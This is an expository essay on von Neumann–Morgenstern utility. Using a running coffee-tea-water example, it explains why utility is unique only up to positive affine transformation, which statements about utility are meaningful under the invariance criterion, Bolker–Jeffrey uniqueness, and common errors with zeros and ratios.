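# Which statements about utility are meaningful when utility is unique only up to positive affine transformation

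## What does an expected-utility scale fix, and what does it leave open?

In economics and decision theory, utility is a number that represents an outcome's place in a person's preferences. Expected-utility theory extends the idea to gambles, which are options that can lead to different outcomes, each with some probability. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If coffee has utility 10 for someone and water has utility 2, a coin toss between the two has an expected utility of 6. According to the theory, a rational person picks the gamble with the highest expected utility.

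Early in the twentieth century, ordinalists such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto thought that nothing could determine numbers like the 10 and the 2. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Preference* sets out their reasoning. Someone who chooses coffee over tea, and tea over water, shows how they rank the drinks, but not that coffee is worth twice as much as tea, or exactly 5. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. If such choices were the only evidence, expected-utility theory would be in serious trouble, because the ranking of gambles would often depend on which list of numbers someone happened to write down.

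In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to measure utility using choices between gambles as well as choices between sure things. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Their method assigns outcomes numbers, called von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities, such that a person prefers one gamble to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. Preferences restrict these numbers far more than the ordinalists expected, but the zero and the unit remain arbitrary.

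### The axioms

The method works only for a person whose preferences meet certain conditions. Textbooks word these conditions differently, and Schwarz lists five. A sure outcome counts as a gamble with only one possible result.

Completeness means that a person comparing any two gambles either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water also prefers coffee to water, and that indifference carries over in the same way. Continuity means that if the person ranks tea between coffee and water, then some gamble on coffee and water is better than tea and another is worse.

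Independence says that mixing the same chance of some third thing into two options leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a person prefers tea to water and is offered two gambles on a coin toss. Both give coffee on tails, but on heads one gives tea and the other gives water. The person should prefer the gamble with tea, because the two differ only in what heads brings. The fifth condition, reduction, says that only the overall probabilities matter, so a gamble whose prize is a ticket for another gamble is exactly as good as a single draw with the same final chances. Modern statements often build reduction into the definition of a gamble. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018), for instance, assumes only a complete and transitive ordering, continuity and independence.

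A person's preferences can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) conditions without logical contradiction. Someone might prefer coffee to tea but keep the tea rather than accept a gamble between coffee and water, however small the chance of water. These preferences violate continuity, so the method can't assign a utility to tea. Whether they are irrational is a separate dispute. The theorem guarantees that vNM utilities exist for people who satisfy the conditions.

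### Building a scale from gambles

Suppose a person prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. We can assign coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. These numbers are arbitrary except for their order, like the 0 and 100 assigned to the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. The person then chooses between tea for certain and a gamble that yields coffee with probability p and water otherwise. The person prefers the gamble when p is close to 1 and tea when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, the person is indifferent, and that value is the utility of tea. If this happens at p = 0.5, tea has a utility of 0.5.

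A slightly different comparison gives utilities to outcomes outside the range from water (0) to coffee (1). If the person prefers hot chocolate to coffee, we look for a gamble between hot chocolate and water that is as good to them as coffee for certain. If an even gamble meets this condition, half the utility of hot chocolate must equal 1, so hot chocolate gets 2. Similarly, if water for certain is as good as an even gamble between coffee and sour milk, sour milk gets −1.

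The procedure uses the expected-utility rule to find the utilities that the rule needs. This can look circular, but Schwarz replies that the procedure runs the rule backwards, and that anyone who measures a quantity they cannot observe directly has to do something similar. The utilities found from one set of choices also have consequences for others. For example, the person may never have compared gamble A, an even chance of tea or water, with gamble B, a 30% chance of coffee and otherwise water. But tea is as good as an even gamble on coffee and water, so by independence, replacing tea with that gamble makes A no better or worse. By reduction, A is then as good as a 25% chance of coffee and otherwise water. B offers a better chance of coffee, so the person must prefer B. The expected utilities, 0.25 for A and 0.30 for B, give the same ranking.

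That example illustrates most of the theorem. Every gamble can be reduced in the same way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the one with the higher chance of the best outcome is preferred.

Actual choices are imperfect evidence of the preferences involved. In Schwarz's example, someone offered an apple or a banana may take the apple only because they mistake the banana for a wax one. The offer itself can also change what a person believes. The theorem therefore concerns how a person ranks the gambles given what they now believe and want, and hypothetical offers are a way to learn that ranking.

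### Changing the zero and the unit

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Someone else might use a scale u with coffee at 10 and water at 2, and the same even gamble would then put tea at 6. A third person might prefer the scale v = 3u − 20, on which coffee is 10, tea is −2 and water is −14. Coffee has the same number on both scales only by coincidence. Tea is still halfway between the other two, as it must be.

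| | First scale | u | v = 3u − 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Tea | 0.5 | 6 | −2 |
| Water | 0 | 2 | −14 |
| Gamble A (tea or water, even chances) | 0.25 | 4 | −8 |
| Gamble B (30% coffee, 70% water) | 0.3 | 4.4 | −6.8 |

B has a higher expected utility than A in every column, and the ranking of any other pair of gambles would also stay the same. Multiplying every utility by 3 multiplies each gamble's expected utility by 3. Subtracting 20 from every utility subtracts 20 from each expected utility, because a gamble's probabilities add up to 1. Neither change affects the ranking. The same holds for any positive affine transformation, which replaces u with au + b, where a is greater than zero. Here a changes the unit and b moves the zero. A negative a would reverse the ranking.

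The converse is more surprising. Any two functions that both represent the same preferences by expected value must differ by a positive affine transformation, so there are no other options. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. Let U and V be two such functions, and pick two outcomes x and y, with x preferred to y. Take any outcome z that ranks between them. On the U scale, z lies some fraction λ of the way up from y to x:

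λ = (U(z) − U(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)).

A gamble that gives x with probability λ and y otherwise therefore has an expected U exactly equal to U(z), so the person is indifferent between z and that gamble. But V represents the same preferences, also by expected value. The gamble and z must come out equal on the V scale too, which means that

V(z) = λV(x) + (1 − λ)V(y).

Put the first equation into the second and the result has the form V(z) = aU(z) + b, where

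a = (V(x) − V(y)) / (U(x) − U(y)) and b = (U(x)V(y) − U(y)V(x)) / (U(x) − U(y)).

Neither a nor b depends on z, so the same a and b work for every outcome between x and y, and a is positive because both functions assign x a higher value than y. For an outcome better than x or worse than y, the same reasoning works with that outcome as one of the gamble's possible results. In the example, with coffee as x and water as y, a is (10 + 14)/(10 − 2) = 3 and b is (−140 − 20)/8 = −20, so the values of two drinks are enough to recover the formula for v.

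Once someone has chosen numbers for two outcomes that the person does not rank equally, the person's preferences determine every other number. This is the reply to the ordinalists. With coffee at 10 and water at 2, tea must be at 6, not 7, although different numbers for coffee and water could have put tea at 100.

### Three kinds of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens provided the standard vocabulary for this sort of freedom. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its members ended about as divided as they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) suggested that they had been arguing over the word "measurement", and that it was more useful to sort scales by how one can change the numbers and still have them serve their purpose.

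Mineral hardness is an ordinal scale. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, so its zero and unit are both conventional. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second is twice the first in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. Length is a ratio scale, so only its unit is conventional. An arm that is four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches.

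Stevens's test starts with the ratio scale. If one can add a constant to every number without loss, the scale is not a ratio scale. If one can also square or cube the numbers without loss, it is not even an interval scale. Utility is not a ratio scale, since adding a constant changes no choice between gambles. But squaring utilities does lose information. If coffee has a utility of 10, tea 6 and water 2, squaring gives 100, 36 and 4. The order is the same, but an even gamble between coffee and water now averages 52, against 36 for tea. Anyone who used the squared numbers to predict choices would expect the person to prefer the gamble, when in fact the person is indifferent.

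Because vNM utility is unique only up to positive affine transformation, it is measured on an interval scale. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) lists cardinal utility as an example of such a scale, along with temperature, calendar dates and position along a line. The classification matters because, under the invariance criterion, a numerical statement is meaningful only if it has the same truth value on every permitted scale.

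### Why the expectation rule matters

The uniqueness result does not cover every way of ranking the gambles numerically. The squared numbers gave the wrong ranking because the calculation squared the utilities before averaging them. Taking each gamble's expected utility on the u scale and then squaring it always gives the right ranking: 36 for tea, 36 for the even gamble on coffee and water, 16 for gamble A and 19.36 for gamble B. Yet no positive affine transformation of u produces these numbers.

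The uniqueness result covers only functions that assign each gamble the expected value of the numbers they assign to its outcomes. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* states that every other function representing vNM preferences is an increasing transformation of one with this property. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2004) describes how he and the economist Amartya Sen used this fact to argue that vNM theory is really an ordinal theory. They argue that any increasing transformation of a vNM utility function represents the preferences over gambles just as well.

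They are right about the mathematics, but how much it matters depends on how the numbers are used. Nothing is lost by keeping the expectation rule to predict choices between gambles, and under that rule only the zero and the unit are left to choose. Using the numbers to measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another requires a reason beyond the axioms for treating the rule as more than a convenience.

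Suppes and Zinnes point out that a scale type belongs to a set of numbers together with the numerical relations that represent the facts, not to the numbers alone, and that changing those relations can change which transformations are permissible. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott 2026) illustrates this with length. People normally add the lengths of two rods to get the length of the rods laid end to end. But one could instead replace each length of x metres with 10^x and multiply, without losing any facts about the rods.

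We can do the same with the drinks by replacing each u with 2 raised to the power u, so that coffee is 1,024, tea is 64 and water is 4. We then value an even gamble by the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, instead of the ordinary average. For coffee and water that is the square root of 4,096, or 64, the same as tea. For other odds, we raise each number to the power of its probability and multiply the results. Every choice between gambles comes out as before, but the permitted changes of scale are now raising all the numbers to the same positive power and multiplying them by a positive constant. The person is still indifferent between tea and the even gamble, because that indifference is a fact about preferences and doesn't depend on the numbers used to represent them.

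The probabilities must also be held fixed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could take them as given because their gambles have known odds. Ramsey could not, so he began by looking for a proposition whose truth the person does not care about, such as that the number of stars is even. If the person is indifferent between "coffee if even, water if odd" and the reverse, their degree of belief in "even" must be one half, and the proposition can serve as a fair coin. Ramsey's theorem then yields a single set of degrees of belief, along with utilities that are again unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

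Even that depends on a drink having the same utility whether the number of stars is even or odd. Elliott shows what happens without this assumption. Suppose a bet gives coffee, with utility 10, if the number is even, and water, with utility 2, if it is odd. If the two cases are equally probable, the expected utility is half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. It stays the same if we cut the probability of "even" to a quarter, double every utility in that case, and multiply every utility in the other case by two thirds, because a quarter of 20 plus three quarters of 4/3 is also 6. Every other bet on the stars also keeps its expected utility, so the two descriptions fit the same choices among such bets.

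## Which statements about one person's utility are meaningful?

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, introduced the invariance criterion by contrasting two statements about mass. "The mass of the sun is greater than a million" is true in kilograms but false in solar masses, where the mass is exactly 1, so it is not meaningful without a unit. "The sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth" is meaningful because it has the same truth value in every unit. Suppes also pointed out that Newton wrote the first two books of the *Principia* without units. Newton's second law, for instance, makes the change of motion proportional to the force.

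A hypothesis can look testable but fail the criterion. Suppes imagined a psychologist whose test scores only rank people, so any other numbers in the same order would serve equally well. The psychologist proposes that whoever has the lower ratio of score to age also has the lower IQ. Suppose a seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7. The younger child has the lower ratio, 3/7 against 7/12. Replacing the 3 with a 6 preserves the ranking but gives the younger child the higher ratio, 6/7. Whether the data fit the hypothesis therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

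A few years later Suppes and Zinnes made the criterion a definition, so that invariance became sufficient as well as necessary for a statement to be meaningful. In their example, the maximum temperature is 60 degrees Fahrenheit one day, 79 the next and 99 the day after. The first rise is 0.95 times the second, and the ratio is the same in Celsius. Under their definition, meaningfulness depends only on how far the numbers are unique. Other psychologists of the period wanted to restrict the arithmetic instead. One proposal allowed only mathematical operations that match a known physical operation, such as putting two weights in the same pan.

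A meaningful statement can be false. Open Measure's *Meaningful Statement using Scales (Dictionary Entry)* gives the example of someone who claims to be twice as tall as the Obelisk of Theodosius in Istanbul, which is about 20 metres high. The claim is meaningful because it is false in every unit of length.

### Putting statements to the test

The drinks example has three scales we can test statements on. The utilities of hot chocolate, coffee, tea, water and sour milk, in that order, are 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 on the first scale; 18, 10, 6, 2 and −6 on u; and 34, 10, −2, −14 and −38 on v.

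| Statement | First scale | u | v | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee is better than tea | 1 > 0.5 | 10 > 6 | 10 > −2 | Meaningful, true |
| A 30% chance of coffee, otherwise water, is better than an even chance of tea or water | 0.3 > 0.25 | 4.4 > 4 | −6.8 > −8 | Meaningful, true |
| The gap between hot chocolate and coffee is bigger than the gap between coffee and tea | 1 > 0.5 | 8 > 4 | 24 > 12 | Meaningful, true |
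| The gap between hot chocolate and coffee is three times the gap between coffee and tea | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2 | Meaningful, false |
| Water has a utility of 0 | 0 | 2 | −14 | Meaningless |
| Coffee has twice the utility of tea | 1 and 0.5 | 10 and 6 | 10 and −2 | Meaningless |
| Coffee beats tea by 4 units | 0.5 | 4 | 12 | Meaningless |
| Hot chocolate times tea is more than coffee times coffee | 1 = 1 | 108 > 100 | −68 < 100 | Meaningless |

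Checking a statement on three scales can show that it fails, but can't prove that it passes. "Coffee has a utility of 10" is true on u and v, and only the first scale shows that it fails. To prove that a statement passes, we replace every utility u with au + b, where a is greater than zero, and check that the new statement is equivalent to the old one.

A positive affine transformation never changes how outcomes or gambles rank, so the first two statements in the table pass at once. In a difference, b cancels:

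(au(A) + b) − (au(B) + b) = a(u(A) − u(B)).

The transformation therefore multiplies every difference in utility by the same positive factor a. This can't change which of two differences is bigger, and a cancels when we divide one difference by the other. But it can change the size of each difference, so the statement that a difference is "4 units" isn't meaningful.

Whether a statement about utility is meaningful depends on the whole statement, so there is no general rule that we may subtract utilities but not add them. Suppes and Zinnes warn against rules of this kind. If temperature has an arbitrary zero, it is meaningless to say that the maximum temperatures on two days add up to more than the maximum on a third. But it is meaningful to say that the average maximum was higher in January than in February, even though computing an average involves addition.

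We can test whether a comparison of weighted sums of utilities is meaningful by moving every term to one side, so that the statement has the form "this sum is greater than zero" or "this sum equals zero", and adding up the weights. If the weights add up to zero, b cancels and the statement is meaningful. Otherwise, some choices of b make the statement true and others make it false. "Coffee has twice the utility of tea" becomes u(coffee) − 2u(tea) = 0, whose weights add up to −1, so it is not meaningful. A comparison of two gambles' expected utilities is meaningful, because its weights are one set of probabilities minus another and so add up to zero.

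Comparing products of utilities is not a meaningful way to rank pairs of drinks in general, because the order can change with the scale. On u, hot chocolate and tea have a product of 108, against 100 for two coffees, so their geometric mean is also higher, at about 10.4 against 10. If we subtract 4 from every utility, the geometric means become about 5.3 and 6, and the order reverses. On v, the product for hot chocolate and tea is negative and has no real square root. Some comparisons of products do hold on every scale. For example, tea lies exactly halfway between coffee and water, so the square of tea's utility is always greater than the product of the utilities of coffee and water.

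Economists also make statements about the shape of a person's utility for money. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their wealth in pounds. This function is concave, which means that the utility of the average of two amounts is never less than the average of their utilities. Someone with this function prefers £100 for certain to an even chance of £50 or £150. Concavity passes the test because the weights 1, −½ and −½ sum to zero.

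The Arrow–Pratt measure of how averse a person is to small risks is −u''/u', where u' is the slope of the utility function and u'' is the rate at which the slope changes. Adding b to the function changes neither, and multiplying it by a multiplies both by a, so the measure stays the same. For the square-root function at £100, u' is 0.05 and u'' is −0.00025, so the measure is 0.005. The elasticity of utility, xu'/u, is the percentage rise in utility for a 1% rise in wealth. For the same function at £100, it is 100 × 0.05/10, or 0.5. Adding 10 to every utility lowers the elasticity to 0.25, and subtracting 10 makes it undefined because u becomes zero, so its value is not meaningful.

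The Arrow–Pratt measure depends on the unit of money. A measure of 0.005 in pounds is 0.00005 in pence at the same level of wealth. Suppes and Zinnes's definition of meaningfulness covers every measured quantity in a statement, so "the Arrow–Pratt measure is 0.005" is meaningful only if the statement specifies pounds. "The measure is twice as high at £50 as at £100" is meaningful whether or not the statement specifies the measure's unit. The elasticity, by contrast, is the same in pounds and pence but depends on the zero of utility.

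### Why ratios of differences are enough

We can calculate every quantity that positive affine transformations leave unchanged if we know the ratios of utility differences and which of two outcomes the person prefers.

To see why, let F be any quantity that we calculate from a person's utilities and that doesn't change when u becomes au + b. Choose two outcomes x and y, with x preferred to y, and rescale so that x has a utility of 1 and y has a utility of 0. Every other outcome z then has the utility

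u*(z) = (u(z) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)).

Changing from u to u* is a permitted change of scale, so F has the same value on both scales. Every number on the u* scale is a ratio of utility differences, so F is a function of such ratios. Conversely, these ratios are invariant, so any quantity calculated only from them is invariant too. With five drinks, two serve as anchors and three ratios determine the utilities of the other three on the u* scale.

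We also need the order because two people with opposite preferences can have the same ratios of differences. If we multiply every utility by −1, all the ratios stay the same, but sour milk becomes the best drink and hot chocolate the worst.

The gambles used to build the scale give these ratios directly. If z ranks between x and y, u*(z) is the person's indifference probability, as it was for tea. If z is better than x, u*(z) is 1/p, where p is the chance of z in the gamble on z and y that is as good as x. If z is worse than y, u*(z) is −q/(1 − q), where q is the chance of x in the gamble on x and z that is as good as y.

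Calculating any other ratio of differences takes up to four of these indifference probabilities. If hot chocolate and sour milk are the anchors, the probabilities are 2/3 for coffee, 1/2 for tea and 1/3 for water. The gap between hot chocolate and coffee is therefore 1/3, the gap between tea and water is 1/6, and their ratio is 2. To find out only which gap is bigger, we need only ask whether the person prefers an even chance of hot chocolate or water to an even chance of coffee or tea. They do exactly when the gap between hot chocolate and coffee is the bigger one. Their answer doesn't show whether the bigger gap also reflects a stronger preference.

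Even the Arrow–Pratt measure can be calculated from indifference probabilities. Suppose someone with £100 and the square-root utility function can bet £1. They are indifferent when their chance of winning is about 50.125%, or about 1.005 times their chance of losing. Subtracting 1 from this ratio and dividing by the £1 stake gives about 0.005 per pound. The calculation gets closer to the exact measure as the stake gets smaller.

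### Theories that fix less

The result about ratios depends on having gambles with every possible probability. Suppes and Zinnes describe a case with much less evidence, where we know only how the differences between outcomes compare in size. Suppose there are three outcomes, with values of 1, 1.5 and 3. If we hold the lower two values fixed, the third could be any number above 2, because we know only that the upper gap is bigger than the lower one. "The upper gap is three times the lower one" is therefore meaningless. With twenty or more reasonably spaced outcomes, the many comparisons restrict each value to a narrow range. For such cases Suppes and Zinnes suggest replacing exact statements with approximate ones. If a person's indifference probability for tea could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, "tea is within 0.05 of halfway between water and coffee" is meaningful, but "tea is halfway between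 water and coffee" is not.

A full theory of expected utility can also leave ratios of differences open. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey applied preference to propositions, such as "I will have coffee today". Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, developed the theory's mathematical foundations. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains how it differs from the theories that economists normally use. Those theories build gambles by attaching outcomes to arbitrary events, for example fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No coin toss can bring that about, so the person has to imagine an impossible gamble. In Jeffrey's theory, people combine propositions only with "or", and each proposition keeps the probability that they actually give it. If A and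 B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

U(A or B) = (P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

This theory doesn't need the independence axiom. It uses a weaker condition, that "A or B" ranks somewhere between A and B, along with a condition that makes comparisons of probability consistent. But preferences of this kind determine the numbers less tightly. Bolker's uniqueness theorem permits any change of the form

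U' = (aU + b) / (cU + d), with P' = P(cU + d),

where ad − bc is positive, cU + d is positive for every proposition, and the new probabilities still add up to 1. Mathematicians call this change in U a fractional linear transformation. If c is zero, it is an ordinary positive affine transformation. If c is anything else, it stretches some parts of the scale more than others, and the probabilities change to compensate.

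Suppose a person will have exactly one of coffee, tea and water today, and let a = 3, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1.

| Proposition | P | U | P' | U' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Coffee or tea | 2/3 | 0.5 | 5/6 | 1.2 |
| Tea | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Coffee or water | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Tea or water | 2/3 | −0.5 | 1/2 | −2 |
| Water | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −6 |

Both descriptions rank the six propositions in the same order. They also rank any finer descriptions of the day in the same order, provided that none has an original utility of −2 or lower. But the gap between coffee and tea is equal to the gap between tea and water on U, and only a third as large on U'. The person is indifferent between "tea" and "coffee or water". This fits a person who thinks coffee and water are equally probable and puts tea halfway between them, but it fits equally well a person who thinks coffee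 is three times as probable as water and puts tea three times as close to coffee as to water.

"Tea is halfway between coffee and water" is therefore meaningful in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and meaningless in this one. A more complicated quantity, the cross-ratio, is still meaningful. For coffee, "coffee or tea", tea and water, it is one ratio divided by another. The first ratio is the gap from tea up to coffee divided by the gap from tea up to "coffee or tea". The second is the same except that both gaps are measured from water instead of tea. On U, the cross-ratio is 2 divided by 4/3, or 1.5. On U', it is 5/3 divided by 10/9, which is also 1.5.

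Broome notes that c must be zero in one case, when a person's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because otherwise cU + d would be negative for some proposition. The permitted changes are then the usual positive affine ones, and the probabilities are unique. Evidence about beliefs, used alongside preferences, can also restore ratios of differences. If the person regards coffee and water as equally probable, the second description in the table is wrong. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives conditions under which preferences and comparisons of confidence together determine a unique probability function. In Jeffrey's theory, fixing the probabilities would also force c to be zero.

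How much this matters depends on what one accepts as evidence. Jeffrey thought the theory's main advantage was that it lets people keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. An economist willing to ask about impossible gambles has more preferences to work with, so fewer utility scales fit them.

Even in Jeffrey's theory, some apparent disagreements are only about scaling. In the table, a proposition that is certain to be true ("coffee, tea or water") has a utility of 0. Suppose the person then learns that there is no coffee. If tea and water keep their utilities of 0 and −1, the utility of the certain proposition falls to −0.5. If the certain proposition stays at 0, tea and water become 0.5 and −0.5. Schwarz argues that there is nothing to debate between these two descriptions, and compares the question to whether physical temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

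### Is invariance the right test?

Suppes found a logical difficulty, which is that meaningless statements can combine into a meaningful one. "Tea has a utility of 0" and "tea does not have a utility of 0" are both meaningless, but "tea either has a utility of 0 or does not" is true on every scale, so it counts as meaningful. One could instead require every part of a statement to be meaningful, but then valid reasoning can lead from a meaningful truth to a meaningless conclusion. For example, "every number greater than 2 is greater than 1" is a truth of arithmetic and mentions no measurement, so it is meaningful. It entails "if tea's utility is greater than 2, it is greater than 1", which is meaningless under the stricter rule because both of its parts are meaningless.

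Suppes's solution was a logic with three values: true, false and meaningless. A sentence with any meaningless part is meaningless, and every line of a proof must be meaningful. The drawback is that "tea either has a utility of 0 or does not" no longer counts as true. Suppes thought this logic more natural than ordinary logic for a language about measurement. The choice of logic makes no difference to the statements in the drinks table, because none of them is built from smaller statements.

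A more far-reaching objection is that anyone can make a "meaningless" statement meaningful by completing it. A person who says that tea has a utility of 6 presumably has a scale in mind, and can add that it puts water at 2 and coffee at 10. The longer statement is meaningful, because it is equivalent to saying that tea is halfway between the two. As a formula, it is u(tea) = 6k + m, where k is (u(coffee) − u(water))/8 and m is u(water) − 2k. On u, k is 1 and m is 0. On v, k is 3 and m is −20, so tea is correctly at −2. The same can be done for any statement with a clear sense, by writing in the constants that vary with the scale.

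Suppes and Zinnes accept constants of this kind. They count "y is proportional to x" as meaningful for two ratio scales, although the constant of proportionality changes with the units. For interval scales a single constant isn't enough. If x takes the values 1 and 2 while y takes the values 2 and 4, then y is always twice x. Adding 1 to every value makes y 3/2 of x in one case and 5/3 in the other. The statement is meaningful again if it also includes a constant for each scale's zero point.

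If every statement that fails the invariance criterion has a version that passes, the criterion doesn't exclude any possible fact. According to this objection, the criterion is useful only for testing whether a statement follows from given laws. A statement that follows must be invariant without any constants beyond those already in the laws. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't single out an outcome as the zero or a difference as the unit. So the fact that someone meets them doesn't imply that tea has a utility of 6 for that person, or even a positive utility. Anyone who makes such a claim has to say what fixes the scale. This conclusion is weaker than calling the claim meaningless, but it is enough to support the verdicts in the drinks table.

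Defenders of the criterion think it also constrains the form of scientific laws. Falmagne, in *Meaningfulness as a Symmetry and Invariance Axiom*, argues that measurement units "have no representation in nature", so a law whose form changed with the units would describe the world poorly. Falmagne and Doble (2016), in *Meaningfulness as a 'Principle of Theory Construction'*, treat invariance as an axiom and combine it with fairly weak further conditions to derive exact laws, including the Pythagorean theorem. A critic can accept these derivations but reply that they depend on an assumption about which constants a law may contain. If a law could include new constants that vary with the units, invariance alone would not narrow down its form.

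Some critics object instead to the list of permitted transformations. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza 2025) discusses the philosopher Philippi's complaint that Stevens's scale types impose rules on scientists from outside. Philippi describes a researcher who would allow any smooth increasing transformation that never gets steeper. This rule permits the square root but not its inverse, squaring. On u, the gap between water and tea equals the gap between tea and coffee. Philippi's transformations can make the lower gap bigger than the upper one but never smaller, so "the lower gap is at least as big" stays true, while "the gaps are equal" can become false. Rizza replies that measurement theory can handle such cases, and that the familiar short list of scale types follows from modelling choices that researchers are free to drop. With utility, the choices are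 to rank gambles by expected value and to consider every possible gamble. Someone who rejects either choice has a reason to reject the resulting verdicts about which statements are meaningful.

Researchers also disagree about which transformations to test a statement against when a scale has ends. The psychologist Duncan Luce tested relations by automorphisms, which rearrange all the objects in a system without disturbing its structure. Roberts (1980), in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*, argued that one must also consider endomorphisms, which may map the whole system into a part of itself. The difference matters when a person has a best and a worst outcome, such as coffee with a utility of 1 and water with a utility of 0. An automorphism must keep the best outcome best and the worst outcome worst while preserving the structure of gambles, so it can't change the utility of anything in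 between. "This gamble has a utility of 0.5" therefore passes Luce's test. Halving every utility is an endomorphism, because it maps the range from 0 to 1 into the range from 0 to 0.5. It changes the gamble's utility to 0.25, so the statement fails if endomorphisms are considered too.

A defender of Luce's test could say that the gamble's position is a fact about the person's preferences, since the gamble is exactly as good as an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. Roberts's test also counts the statement as meaningful once it names those two outcomes, because "this gamble is halfway between coffee and water" is about a ratio of utility differences, which doesn't change when every utility is halved. On this example, the two tests differ only in whether a statement may refer to the ends of the scale without naming the outcomes there.

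The example also shows why invariance might not be sufficient for meaning. When the only automorphism is the one that leaves everything in place, every statement is invariant. In *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness* (2006), a review of Louis Narens's book *Theories of Meaningfulness*, Suppes agrees that this happens with some axiom systems for probability, and that meaningfulness requires more than invariance. Narens adds a definability criterion, under which a concept is meaningful if one can define it from concepts that are already meaningful. Suppes and Zinnes had conceded in a footnote that invariance may be only a necessary condition. In classical mechanics, for example, one might also require that a statement stay true for an observer moving at a constant velocity.

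For von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the result about ratios of differences removes much of this doubt. If changing the zero and unit never changes whether a statement is true, its truth depends only on the person's ranking and indifference probabilities, so preferences between gambles settle it. Some of these statements are still not worth asking about. For example, whether the third decimal place of tea's indifference probability is odd or even doesn't depend on the zero and unit, but no theory of choice uses it.

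## What goes wrong with zeros, ratios and units, and when is a zero legitimate?

People who know that utility has no natural zero or unit can still slip into treating it as if it had both. *Terminology suggestion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word "utils" encourages this because it makes utility sound like a quantity of stuff that one can add up or double. It proposes "degrees utility" instead.

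### Rescaling some outcomes but not others

Liron (2016), in *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, imagines someone who gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate a utility of 8. A 50% chance of chocolate has an expected utility of 4, so the person prefers it to vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to every utility should not change this preference. But vanilla now has a utility of 7 and chocolate 12, and half of 12 is 6, so the person seems to prefer vanilla.

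The calculation leaves out one of the gamble's possible outcomes, getting no ice cream. That outcome was easy to forget because its utility was originally 0. Adding 4 raises its utility to 4, so the gamble's expected utility is half of 12 plus half of 4, or 8, which is still more than 7. Listing every outcome before changing the scale, including any with a utility of 0, avoids this error.

### Reading too much into the numbers

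Subtracting 5 from the original utilities puts nothing at −5, vanilla at −2 and chocolate at 3. Vanilla now has a negative utility, but the person still prefers it to nothing, so the negative sign doesn't mean they want to avoid it. A sound claim states the comparison, as in "vanilla is better than nothing." *Pinpointing Utility*, another LessWrong essay, describes a choice in hell between a date with Satan, a month of roasting in a lake of fire, and the loss of a couple of hundred billion lives. All three are terrible, but setting the best at 1 and the worst at 0 removes the negative signs without affecting the choice.

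If chocolate has utility 8, vanilla 3 and nothing 0, chocolate seems to be 2.67 times as good as vanilla. But adding 4 to every utility changes the first two numbers to 12 and 7, and the ratio falls to 1.71. A commenter on Liron's puzzle pointed out that the 2.67 survives if we measure from "nothing", because (8 − 0)/(3 − 0) and (12 − 4)/(7 − 4) are both 8/3. A sound claim therefore mentions all three outcomes, as in "the step from nothing to chocolate is 8/3 times the step from nothing to vanilla". Equivalently, vanilla for certain is as good as a 3/8 chance of chocolate and otherwise nothing. The ratio depends on the starting point, so if boiled cabbage is at −2 on the original scale, the step from cabbage to chocolate is only twice the step from cabbage to vanilla.

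These ratios compare differences in utility, so they are not exchange rates between quantities of things. *Pinpointing Utility* describes someone for whom a day as a whale is "500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day", where the unit is the difference that one sandwich makes to a normal day. This means they are indifferent between a normal day with a sandwich and a gamble that gives a 1/500 chance of a day as a whale and a normal day otherwise. They need not prefer 500 sandwiches to a day as a whale, or want 500 sandwiches at all.

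Percentage gains have the same problem as ratios. Switching from vanilla to chocolate raises utility by 167% on the original scale and by 71% after we add 4. If we subtract 3 instead, vanilla is at 0 and the percentage is undefined. We can fix the claim by expressing the gain as a share of another gain. The gain from vanilla to chocolate is 62.5% of the gain from nothing to chocolate on every scale.

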